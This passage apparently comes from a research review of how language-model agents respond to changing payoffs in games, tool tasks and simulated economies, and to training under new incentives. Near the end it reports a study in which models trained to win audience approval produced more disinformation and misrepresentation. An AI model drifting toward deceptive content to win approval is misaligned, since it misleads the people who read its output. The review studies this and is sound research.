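| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
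| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

Even if scale had no effect, noise would create a gap between the highest and lowest of the ten averages. To allow for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. No shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one for four of the models, while about 1 in 400 did for Claude.

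Much of the effect was present from the first move, when the agents had seen only the prompt. Grok's first-move cooperation varied by 76 points across scales and Gemini's by 37, though Qwen's varied by only 5. The payoffs stated in the prompt must therefore have influenced most of the models.

Larger stakes moved the models in different directions. GPT and Grok cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. These changes partly cancelled out when Han and colleagues averaged the five models, and the gap shrank to 15.4 points. Grok's cooperation rate fell from 88% at a scale of 10 to 65% at 100, then rose to 87% at 1,000. The size of the stakes alone can't easily explain this dip, since the stakes rose throughout.

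The softmax learners described earlier also react to scale, because larger payoffs make their choices less random. But in this game they would defect more as the penalties grew, whereas GPT and Grok defected less. Han and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they calculated how a population of players that imitate successful neighbours would evolve. Constant defection was more common at the largest scale than at the smallest in all 80 settings they tried.

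They suggest four other explanations, which could operate together. The crime story in the prompt stays the same while the penalties change, so its influence relative to the penalties may change. Numbers below 1 are rarer in this kind of text, and models split them into different pieces than other numbers. Each developer trains its models differently after the initial training on text. The models may also have learned a distorted version of how people react to high stakes. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

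The first explanation seems unlikely to be enough. If the penalties simply outweighed the story, the models should defect almost constantly at the largest scale, as game theory predicts. But at 1,000 times the original penalties, they still cooperated on 40% to 87% of moves.

The size of the effect also varied with the prompt's language. Grok's cooperation rate in English ranged from 14% to 100% across the scales, whereas Qwen's rate in French varied by only 8 percentage points. These differences may not come from language itself, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward.

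### When an instruction competes with the payoffs

Before each game, Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. This worked as intended only in Claude and Gemini, and only at scales of 0.25 and above. At those scales, agents told they were cooperative cooperated more than those told they were selfish, by 21 points in Claude and 22 in Gemini. At 0.1 and below, the effect reversed, and agents told they were selfish cooperated more, by 22 points in Claude and 46 in Gemini. GPT showed a weaker reversal at small scales and almost no effect at larger ones.

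Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated on 80% of moves when told it was selfish and 7% when told it was cooperative. Han and colleagues think the story may be responsible, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police, and cooperating with the police means defecting on the partner. This ambiguity would explain why some models do the opposite of what they are told, but not why the effect depends on the size of the penalties.

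Whether Qwen cooperated depended largely on one line of the prompt and far less on the penalties, even when they changed by a factor of 100,000. An experimenter who saw only its average cooperation rate, about 44%, might mistakenly conclude that it was weighing the payoffs and finding the choice difficult.

### Raising the benefit of cooperation

Kundu and colleagues tested both a change in scale and a change that should affect the models' choices. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and varied X from 0 to 100. They explained that similarity referred to how the agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem.

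To see why this could affect a selfish agent, suppose both agents are expected to defect, which gives each of them P. One agent considers cooperating instead. If b is the probability that the other agent's reasoning leads it to make the same switch, cooperating yields bR + (1 − b)S on average. This is better than P if

b > (P − S) / (R − S)

With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.5. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not change the threshold, because the constant cancels. If each agent instead receives an extra 3 whenever the other cooperates, R rises to 5 and T to 6, while S and P stay the same, and the threshold falls to 0.2. An extra 7 lowers it to about 0.11. The formula therefore predicts no response when payoffs are multiplied by a constant and a large response when agents receive a bonus for the other's cooperation.

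Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should reason like this. An agent following evidential decision theory judges an action by what it indicates about the world, including what a similar agent will do. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and because its choice doesn't cause the other agent's, it defects at every level of similarity.

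With the original payoffs, six of the nine models defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues then varied the payoffs for five models:

| Model | Original payoffs | All payoffs × 3 or × 10 | Higher benefit from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B | Reach full cooperation at 60–80% similarity | No qualitative change | Reach almost full cooperation at 10–30% |
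| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% of answers, then falls to zero at high similarity | No qualitative change | More cooperation at low similarity, still falling at high similarity |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects | Always defects | Always defects |

Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma responded as the formula predicts, though with the original payoffs they switched somewhat later than 50%. When Kundu and colleagues raised Gemini's reasoning effort, the switch became sharper, close to the sudden change at 50% that the formula implies. GPT's constant defection fits causal reasoning, but we can't tell from it whether GPT used the payoffs, because causal reasoning leads to defection in every version.

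The researchers also gave the models only a ranking of the outcomes, with no numerical payoffs. In their written reasoning, the models filled in numbers, usually the standard payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then behaved much as they had with the original payoffs, although they cooperated less often around the switching point. When the payoffs are missing, a model may therefore use payoffs it learned in training.

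Gemini and Claude responded to the similarity score even when the prompt explained that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, which was correct because matching coin tosses don't help predict how another agent will play.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Rescaling the payoffs changed cooperation in one study and not in the other, but the studies overlap less than their summaries suggest. Kundu and colleagues only enlarged the payoffs, by up to ten times. The largest changes in Han and colleagues' data occur below the original scale, where the prompt contains fractions such as 0.02 and 0.06. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model whose payoffs both teams rescaled, kept a cooperation rate between 42% and 45% at scales from 1 to 10. Grok, which reacted most strongly to rescaling, took part in the similarity experiment but not in its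 payoff variations.

Kundu and colleagues could also have missed small effects. With ten answers per condition, the measured cooperation rate has a standard error of about 16 points when the true rate is 50%. A shift of 8 points, like Claude's across all ten scales in the other study, would not be visible.

Reasoning may also matter. Kundu and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering. In the other study, a model's 40,000 decisions took about 80,000 tokens of output, or two per decision, so the models gave little more than the name of an option. Writing out the comparison between two payoffs could help a model disregard their scale, which is irrelevant, whereas an immediate answer depends more directly on how the numbers look. However, Gemini responded to similarity in roughly the same way without reasoning, and neither study combined small payoffs with written reasoning.

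The prompts also differed, with one presenting a neutral game about points and the other a crime story with an instruction about character. Claude Haiku 4.5 essentially always defected in the single-round neutral game but cooperated on about 42% of moves in the ten-round crime story. The setting can therefore change a model's behaviour more than any rescaling in these studies changed Claude's.

The difference in payoff ranges is enough to explain most of the apparent conflict. We don't yet know whether reasoning also keeps irrelevant changes from affecting models' choices. Running the neutral game at a hundredth of its original scale, with and without written reasoning, would help answer that question.

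### Familiar games with altered payoffs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changed familiar games to test whether models reason from the payoffs or remember how to play. The models were released in 2024 and 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Most conditions had five repetitions, but those that used the most common of several sampled answers had two.

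In their 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 4 points per round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator earned 1. Playing against copies of themselves, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama cooperated in every round and so earned 64 points. Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1 averaged between about 31 and 49 points, depending on the model and the prompt.

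In one altered version, the researchers kept these payoffs but gave the actions their Stag Hunt names. The stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became more erratic and took longer to adapt to its opponent. In another version, they replaced the payoffs with those of a Stag Hunt. Many models moved towards mutual cooperation, but Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1 often stayed with the safer action.

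The Stag Hunt version is a weak test of whether models use the payoffs. Claude 3.5 and Llama already cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they could do well in the Stag Hunt without using the new payoffs. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, so a model that keeps defecting may have used the new payoffs but predicted that its partner would probably defect.

Rock-Paper-Scissors gives a clearer answer, because its equilibrium moves to a specific new place. In the ordinary game, each win is worth 1, each loss costs 1, and the best strategy is to choose each action a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes whenever Rock met Paper. If the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average payoffs are

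Rock: s − 3p

Paper: 3r − s

Scissors: p − r

At equilibrium, the expected payoffs of all three actions are zero, so r = p and s = 3r. The player should now choose Scissors 60% of the time and Rock and Paper 20% each. If the player instead chooses each action equally often, an opponent that always chooses Paper wins an average of 2/3 of a point per round, or 16 points over a 24-round game.

Many of the models stayed close to equal play, which is what a player would do if it remembered the ordinary game. Stronger models adapted better, and did best against opponents with a predictable pattern. But a model can also learn from the history of play against such opponents, so success against them doesn't prove that it worked out the new strategy from the stated payoffs.

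An agent can find the better action in a Prisoner's Dilemma by comparing two pairs of numbers, but to find a new mixed equilibrium in Rock-Paper-Scissors it must solve several equations at once. The models' failure in Rock-Paper-Scissors is therefore compatible with the sensible responses of Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma to a higher benefit from cooperation. The models that played Rock-Paper-Scissors are also older, and many of them played without extended reasoning.

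### Changing the rules around the game

Designers can also leave the basic game's payoffs unchanged and add an institution that makes cooperation worthwhile. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of institution. They work as follows in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, T = 3, S = 0 and P = 1.

In the repeated game, the same agents meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. Suppose one agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A partner that always cooperates has an expected total payoff of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, while one that always defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7.

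With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see how their current partner has behaved. One version shows only the partner's own record, and another also shows the records of its previous partners.

With mediation, agents can let a third party choose for them. The mediator can promise to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If an agent's partner delegates, delegating yields a payoff of 2 and defecting yields 1. Otherwise, delegating does as well as defecting.

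Contracts let agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator x, defecting alone yields 3 − x and cooperating alone yields x. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better action whatever the partner does.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All the models except GPT-4o date from 2025. Every combination of models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and two other dilemmas three times each, producing more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows average payoffs, not cooperation rates, on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

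| Rules | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no institution | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows a calculation of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. The models themselves stay the same, but how common each one is changes. Without an institution, this switching removes the few agents that cooperate. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes models that cannot make good use of the rules, such as GPT-4o. Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged 0.85 or more.

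These effects are large, and the agents needed no training to produce them. The effects also seem to come from self-interest. According to a second model's classification of their written reasoning, the agents mostly justified their choices, including cooperative ones, by their own payoff and by equilibrium play.

Some of the remaining failures came from the mediators and contracts the agents designed. Each agent proposed one, and the group voted on the proposals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. The other 19% did not, so an agent that defected under one of them may have understood its incentives correctly.

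### When partners keep changing

Cooperation was much weaker when agents changed partners, even though they could see each new partner's record. Average payoffs were 0.32 and 0.23 under the two reputation systems, compared with 0.59 when agents kept the same partner. The reported uncertainties, between 0.10 and 0.14, are large because results vary between games. The difference between the two reputation systems could easily be due to chance.

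The agents' responses to those records help explain the weakness. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in their last round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so agents gained little from a good record. Tewolde and colleagues sometimes found reciprocity among the reasons agents gave under repetition, but not under reputation.

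In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers also varied the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9. This made no difference to cooperation under repetition. Theory does not necessarily predict a difference, since cooperation can be worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.5, as it was in every test. Under reputation, agents cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though they then had less reason to protect their records. One possible cause is that longer games fill the prompt with more history, which the models may handle badly. Cooperation under reputation also improved when the researchers showed the agents fewer past rounds.

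## Do language-model agents notice when incentives change during a run?

A language-model agent reads an announced change in its prompt and can respond on its next move. After a silent change, it has to infer the new payoffs from the record of play. Suppose two agents are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating, and the designer withdraws the bonus without editing the rules in the prompt. In the next round, each agent's history shows a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation, although the rules still list 4.5.

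To adapt, the agent must notice the mismatch, revise its belief about the payoffs, and act on the revised belief. Revising the belief is difficult because a payoff of 3 has more than one possible explanation. The designer may have withdrawn the bonus, which makes defecting the better choice, or cut every payoff by a third, in which case cooperating is still better. The agent can tell which happened only by defecting or by seeing what a partner earns when it defects.

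### Where belief updating fails

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied the links between observations, beliefs and actions in three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). In their repeated two-player games, the model is given the payoffs and all past actions, but not the fixed probabilities with which its opponent chooses. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict such hidden facts from the model's internal activations, and also asked the model to state them. Across three kinds of game, the probe was more accurate than the model's answers in four of five comparisons, which suggests that a model's activations can contain information that its stated beliefs lack.

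Sobotka and colleagues then compared each revision of belief with the one that Bayes' rule prescribes. If the opponent is one of two types, seeing it take action a should change the log odds of type 1 over type 2 by

log [ π₁(a) / π₂(a) ]

where π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities that each type takes that action. If type 1 plays A 80% of the time and type 2 plays it 40% of the time, each A doubles the odds of type 1, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15.

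The beliefs decoded from the models soon stopped following this rule. Llama's early revisions in the two-player games were about the right size, but later ones were too small. The correlation between actual and correct revisions fell below half its starting value by round 10 in those games, and by the third turn in a poker game and a hidden-identity word game. The opponents' strategies never changed, so the study didn't test a silent change directly. But if revisions keep shrinking, a change late in a run will affect the agent's beliefs less than the same change early on.

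In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 beliefs that Llama-3.1-70B stated during two-player poker with exact calculations. The model's revisions to its beliefs were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct revisions was only about 0.06. The model also gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the calculation gave 66%.

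The two results differ partly because one comes from activations and the other from stated answers, and partly because the games were different. In both, though, the size of a revision poorly matched the strength of the evidence, at least after the first few rounds. An agent with this problem will struggle to tell a single odd payoff from a change in the rules.

### Knowing without acting

Even an accurate belief may not change what a model does. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that each model would have earned more in about 95% of the two-player games if it had chosen the best reply to its own decoded belief. Llama's actual play covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play. When the researchers wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' actions changed a lot, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. The models had to answer with a single letter in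 these games, so written reasoning might have brought their actions closer to their beliefs. However, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* examined reasoning traces and also found actions that did not match the reasoning.

The same gap appears in newer models. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a stated probability that stayed the same throughout each game. Contributing a fair share and reaching the target pays more than contributing nothing and missing it only if that probability exceeds one half. When asked separately, several of the five models ranked these two strategies correctly at both low and high risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

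Conversely, an agent may respond well without knowing why the game has changed. In one test, Sobotka and colleagues asked whether models could infer from an opponent's actions which of two payoff tables it had. An agent would face a similar problem if a designer changed its partner's payoffs without telling the agent. The models identified the table poorly, sometimes at close to chance level. But the larger models chose the best reply more often in this test than in tests where the opponent's type was easier to identify, perhaps because they responded directly to the opponent's actions.

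### When the working tools change

Ye tested an unannounced change within a run, using single agents with tools instead of players in a game. In the main experiment, an agent schedules meetings over up to 90 turns. It has three groups of five tools for looking up free times. The groups do the same job under different names, but only one group works at any time, and calls to the others return only a failure message.

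Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye copies the session into three branches. B keeps working in the first, which is the matched control. A works again in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. After turn 65, the two branches that changed each split again in the same way. The agent gets no warning of any change, and its full history stays in the prompt.

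A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, uses the required supporting tools, and avoids forbidden actions such as sending an email unasked. Ye also measured the share of lookup calls that went to the working group, and how often an agent used exactly the same set of groups on every turn between two changes. The table shows the results for four models, with 16 runs each. The first four numeric columns cover turns 41 to 65, and the last covers all the periods after a change.

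| Model | Turns completed, B keeps working | Turns completed, A works again | Turns completed, C works for the first time | Share of calls to C once it works | Periods with one fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 25% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 40% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 17% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 23% | 66% |

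The change to C reduced the share of turns completed, relative to the control, by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 28 for DeepSeek, 40 for MiMo and 41 for Gemini. Switching back to A caused a much smaller drop, except for DeepSeek. All four models had used A successfully at the start, while C had never worked before.

The models reached these results in different ways. DeepSeek often chose a group at the start and kept it through later changes. In one run it stayed with A after B and then C became the working group. At turn 41 it noted in its reasoning that the calls had failed, but it then took meeting times from a supporting tool and finished. In one of MiMo's runs, the agent responded to the same change with eight calls to A and B instead of three. Both agents registered the failures, but neither tried C.

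GPT-5.5 usually called C along with A or B, so it completed most turns even though only a quarter of its calls went to C. This behaviour lowers Ye's overall accuracy score, which multiplies together the shares of calls sent to the working group in successive periods. An agent that sends half its calls to the right group in each of two periods scores only 0.25, even if it completes every turn. In a smaller test of six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 also searched broadly after the change to C. When A later became reliable again, 97% of Claude's calls went to it.

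Sticking with an old tool counts as a failure to switch only if the agent had first settled on it. By turn 40, DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these agents later missed C, they almost always went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its main difficulty was forming a stable preference for the working group, not giving one up.

The experiment tests single agents and the reliability of tools, so it doesn't show how a society responds to new payoffs. GPT-5.5 could also hedge by calling several groups in one turn, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to choose one action. Each failure in Ye's test proved that the tool was not working at that moment, while a low payoff in a game may only mean that a partner was exploring.

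### When the odds reverse

A reversal test is closer to the problem a player faces because its rewards are uncertain. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used one to test Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. The model chose repeatedly between two options. For 50 trials, the first option gave a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%. The odds then swapped without notice.

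An ideal learner would need only a few trials to respond. Suppose it knows that the odds might swap and starts with odds of 50 to 1 against a swap. Each failure of the first option is four times as likely after a swap as before it, and each success is a quarter as likely. The learner therefore needs three more failures than successes, since 4³ = 64, which exceeds 50. After the swap, failures outnumber successes by an average of 0.6 per trial, so this takes about five trials. An agent that gave every past trial equal weight would still estimate a 50% chance of reward after another 50 trials of the first option.

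Centaur's shift to the second option was weak and varied widely across 32 simulated runs. In some runs it chose the first option every time, and in others it chose each about half the time, with little sign that rewards affected its choices. The original large Llama model switched to the second option more clearly, even though Centaur was better at predicting the next choice in a record of someone else's decisions.

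Predicting choices is a weak test of adaptation, because a rule that repeats the last choice is right on most trials and wrong mainly around the switch. When such a rule has to generate its own choices, it may never switch. Namazova and colleagues compared the models with a simulated learner that updates its values much like a Q-learner with γ = 0. They used no human data for this task, so the test shows that Centaur adapts poorly but does not measure how far it falls short of people.

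### Groups whose payoffs change

Few published experiments seem to change the payoffs for a group of language-model agents during a run. Two of the nearest designs are a social-learning bandit with changing payoffs and a test of curriculum learning. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tests curriculum learning across several games, including the Stag Hunt and public goods games. Moving from one of these games to another can change the number of players and the rules as well as the payoffs, so a change in behaviour would be hard to attribute to the payoffs alone.

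In other games, the rules stay fixed but the agents' own actions change what a contribution is worth. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* studies groups that must contribute to a project before it returns anything. As an illustration, suppose each of four agents can contribute 1 per round, and the project returns nothing until it has received 20. After that, each unit contributed gives every agent 0.5. If all four contribute every round, each loses 1 per round for five rounds, then gains 1 per round and breaks even after round 10. But contributing lowers an agent's immediate payoff in both phases, by 1 before the project has received 20 and by 0.5 afterward.

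In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B agents tended to free-ride and their groups stagnated, while Llama3-8B agents reached the profitable phase. Specific numerical promises helped groups cooperate much more than vague slogans did. Groups that mixed different agents were more likely to escape deadlock. External incentives could be ineffective when resources were scarce.

The study attributes the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning and Llama's looser, more altruistic intuitions. Two small models are not enough to establish this, because they also differ in their training data and in how their developers tuned them. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single-round dilemmas with or without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning is not the whole explanation. The stagnation also does not show that Qwen would have missed the start of returns, since the groups that stagnated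 never got that far. If agents know the threshold in advance, the game tests whether they will accept an early loss much more than whether they notice a change.

Huynh and colleagues' game is a more direct test, because contributing can become pointless partway through. The target was 120, and each player could give 0, 2 or 4 per round. Suppose a model gives 2 per round in a group with five scripted partners that always give 4. The pool passes the target in round six, and the model loses whatever it contributes after that. If the partners always give 0 instead, the target is out of reach after round six.

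With these two kinds of partner, no model played the best strategy, which was to contribute nothing. Two of the five kept contributing after the outcome was settled, so the other three seem to have responded to the change, at least in part. The two that continued may not have noticed it, because the prompt listed past contributions but not their total. They may also have been following the prompt's statement that the group "must" reach its target.

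### An announced emergency

*EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much of their income to spend. The households have memories of past events and an index of economic sentiment, and their decisions affect prices and wages. To test an announced event, the researchers added the US declaration of a COVID-19 national emergency to every agent's prompt from March 2020 in the simulation. They changed nothing else and compared the result with a run without the announcement.

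Unemployment rose sharply, then partly fell back but stayed above the comparison run's level through 2021. Households wrote in their reasoning that they planned to save more and find other sources of income. Liu and colleagues conclude that a text prompt is enough to transmit an economic shock to the simulated society.

The comparison shows that the announcement had an effect, but not that the agents were responding to incentives. The formulas for wages, prices and taxes did not change, so each choice initially earned the same reward as before. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, whose training text describes the job losses and slow recovery of 2020 and 2021. The model could reproduce this history from memory without weighing costs or benefits.

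EconAI's equations make the rise in unemployment harder to explain as an adjustment to bad news. In them, negative sentiment lowers spending but increases willingness to work, which on its own should reduce unemployment. Lower spending could still have discouraged work by reducing wages, but the published result doesn't distinguish this effect from the model simply associating March 2020 with people losing their jobs.

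Wording can also change agents' behaviour when payoffs stay the same and there is no historical event to recall. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that rewriting agents' personas in a different format, with the same meaning, lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in a repeated two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma.

A better test would vary the announcement and the economy separately. One group of agents would read about an emergency while wages stayed the same, another would face lower wages without an announcement, a third would get both, and a control group would get neither. Inventing an emergency with economic effects unlike those of 2020 would make it less useful for agents to recall that year. If agents responded as strongly to the announcement alone as to both together, the lower wages would explain little of their behaviour.

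### Helping agents discard old evidence

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys models that learn from the record in their prompt while their weights stay fixed. An unannounced change in the environment makes part of that record misleading, so the agent has to decide which past rewards still apply as well as what to do next.

The simplest proposed remedy is to forget, either by dropping old rounds or by giving them less weight. A shorter history lets an agent respond to new evidence sooner, but it also makes the agent more likely to mistake chance for a change in the odds. In the reversal test, an agent that remembered only the last ten trials of an option that gave a reward 80% of the time would see five or fewer rewards about 3% of the time, even if the odds had not changed. Forgetting also discards knowledge that may become useful again.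 All four of Ye's main models did better when A returned than when C was new, and an agent that had lost its record of A might not have had this advantage.

Under other proposals, a system would try to identify outdated evidence instead of discarding everything old. It could look for a point at which outcomes changed and separate the records from before and after it. It could also store memories of each set of conditions and retrieve those that match current conditions. Run and Ding list such methods among the field's open problems. They also argue that the usual evaluations, which measure average reward or success on new tasks, do not show whether an agent can recover from a change. They recommend measuring dynamic regret, sensitivity to outdated evidence and recovery after each change.

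Ye directly tested a simpler remedy, an instruction to reuse the tool that worked most recently and switch groups as soon as a tool fails. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's average accuracy score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. In a handful of runs, a clearer error message saying that a tool was temporarily unavailable barely changed GPT-5.5's or DeepSeek's scores. These two models could evidently switch, but knowing that a tool had failed was not enough to make them do so reliably.

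The instruction suits a test in which one failure proves that a tool has stopped working. With uncertain rewards, it would make agents switch too often. In the reversal test, an agent that switched after every failure would adapt quickly when the odds swapped. But while the odds were stable, it would choose the better option only 80% of the time. It would earn a reward in 68% of trials, compared with 80% for an agent that always chose the better option.

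Changing what agents in a group remember can affect how much they cooperate, even when incentives stay the same. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall reduces cooperative intent among language-model agents in repeated social dilemmas. If a designer shortened the agents' histories to help them respond to a new bonus, the shorter histories alone might increase cooperation. To measure the bonus's effect, the designer would need a control group with equally short histories and no bonus.

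## What changes when language-model agents are trained or selected under new incentives?

An experimenter can undo in-context adaptation by clearing the history from the prompt. Incentives can also change the agents themselves, and those changes can outlast the incentives that caused them.

A population of language-model agents can adapt to new incentives in four main ways. A developer can update a model's weights so that it produces more of the behavior that earned a reward. Selection removes unsuccessful agents and replaces them with copies of successful ones. Under imitation, an agent stays in the population but copies the strategy of a peer that earned a higher reward. Finally, an agent can rewrite its own instructions after reviewing its results.

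| Route | What changes | What remains after the incentive ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | The model's weights | The trained behaviour, until further training changes it |
| Selection | Which agents are in the population | The surviving types. Lost types return only through mutation or if a designer brings them back |
| Imitation | Which strategy each agent follows | The strategies still in use. Agents can copy these under the new payoffs, but not one that nobody follows any more |
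| Self-rewriting | The text of an agent's instructions | The new text, until the agent or its operator edits it |

The last column follows from how each process works. Most of the experiments below did not test it, because they kept incentives fixed once training or selection began.

### Can a model unlearn a selfish strategy?

The exception is an experiment in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) that changed the reward partway through training. It used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-weight model, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 1.

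Besides the game's own payoffs, they used two kinds of moral reward. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating raises this sum from 2 to 4 against a defector and from 4 to 6 against a cooperator. The deontological reward penalises an agent for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and is otherwise zero. Two agents stuck in mutual defection would never incur this penalty, so it gives them no direct reason to start cooperating.

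To test unlearning, Tennant and colleagues first trained the model on the game's payoffs and then switched to a moral reward. They report that the model could unlearn the selfish strategy it had developed, so trained selfishness is reversible, at least in a small model playing a simple game. The reversal came from training on a new reward that opposed the old behaviour. If they had only stopped rewarding selfish play and ended the training, the model's weights would not have changed.

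Training can also affect behaviour outside the game or task that supplied the rewards. Tennant and colleagues found that some moral strategies carried over to other simple games. In *MoralReason* (2025), 150 steps of reinforcement learning shifted a model's choices towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning in dilemmas unlike those in its training, though virtue ethics was harder to teach. After a designer withdraws an incentive in one setting, its effects may therefore still appear in others.

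A developer can also train a model directly on the moves it should make. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes how to calculate the best moves for a self-interested agent and for a morally motivated one, then fine-tune GPT-4o to reproduce them. The calculation assumes fixed beliefs about how a partner will behave. A model trained this way has not learned from the consequences of its moves, so it may keep making the same ones when partners or payoffs change.

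### Training for an audience's approval

Harmful behaviour can increase even when nobody rewards it directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

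After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9%. The next table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, detected harmful content before and after this training.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
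| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Across 1,024 test products, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to about 13. The number of its posts containing disinformation rose much more clearly, from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, so the two goals do not always conflict.

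El and Zou's headline figures also combine results from different conditions. For elections, they report a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the disinformation from Qwen, whose vote share rose less. Qwen's sales pitches also became less accurate, while their win rate rose by only half a point.

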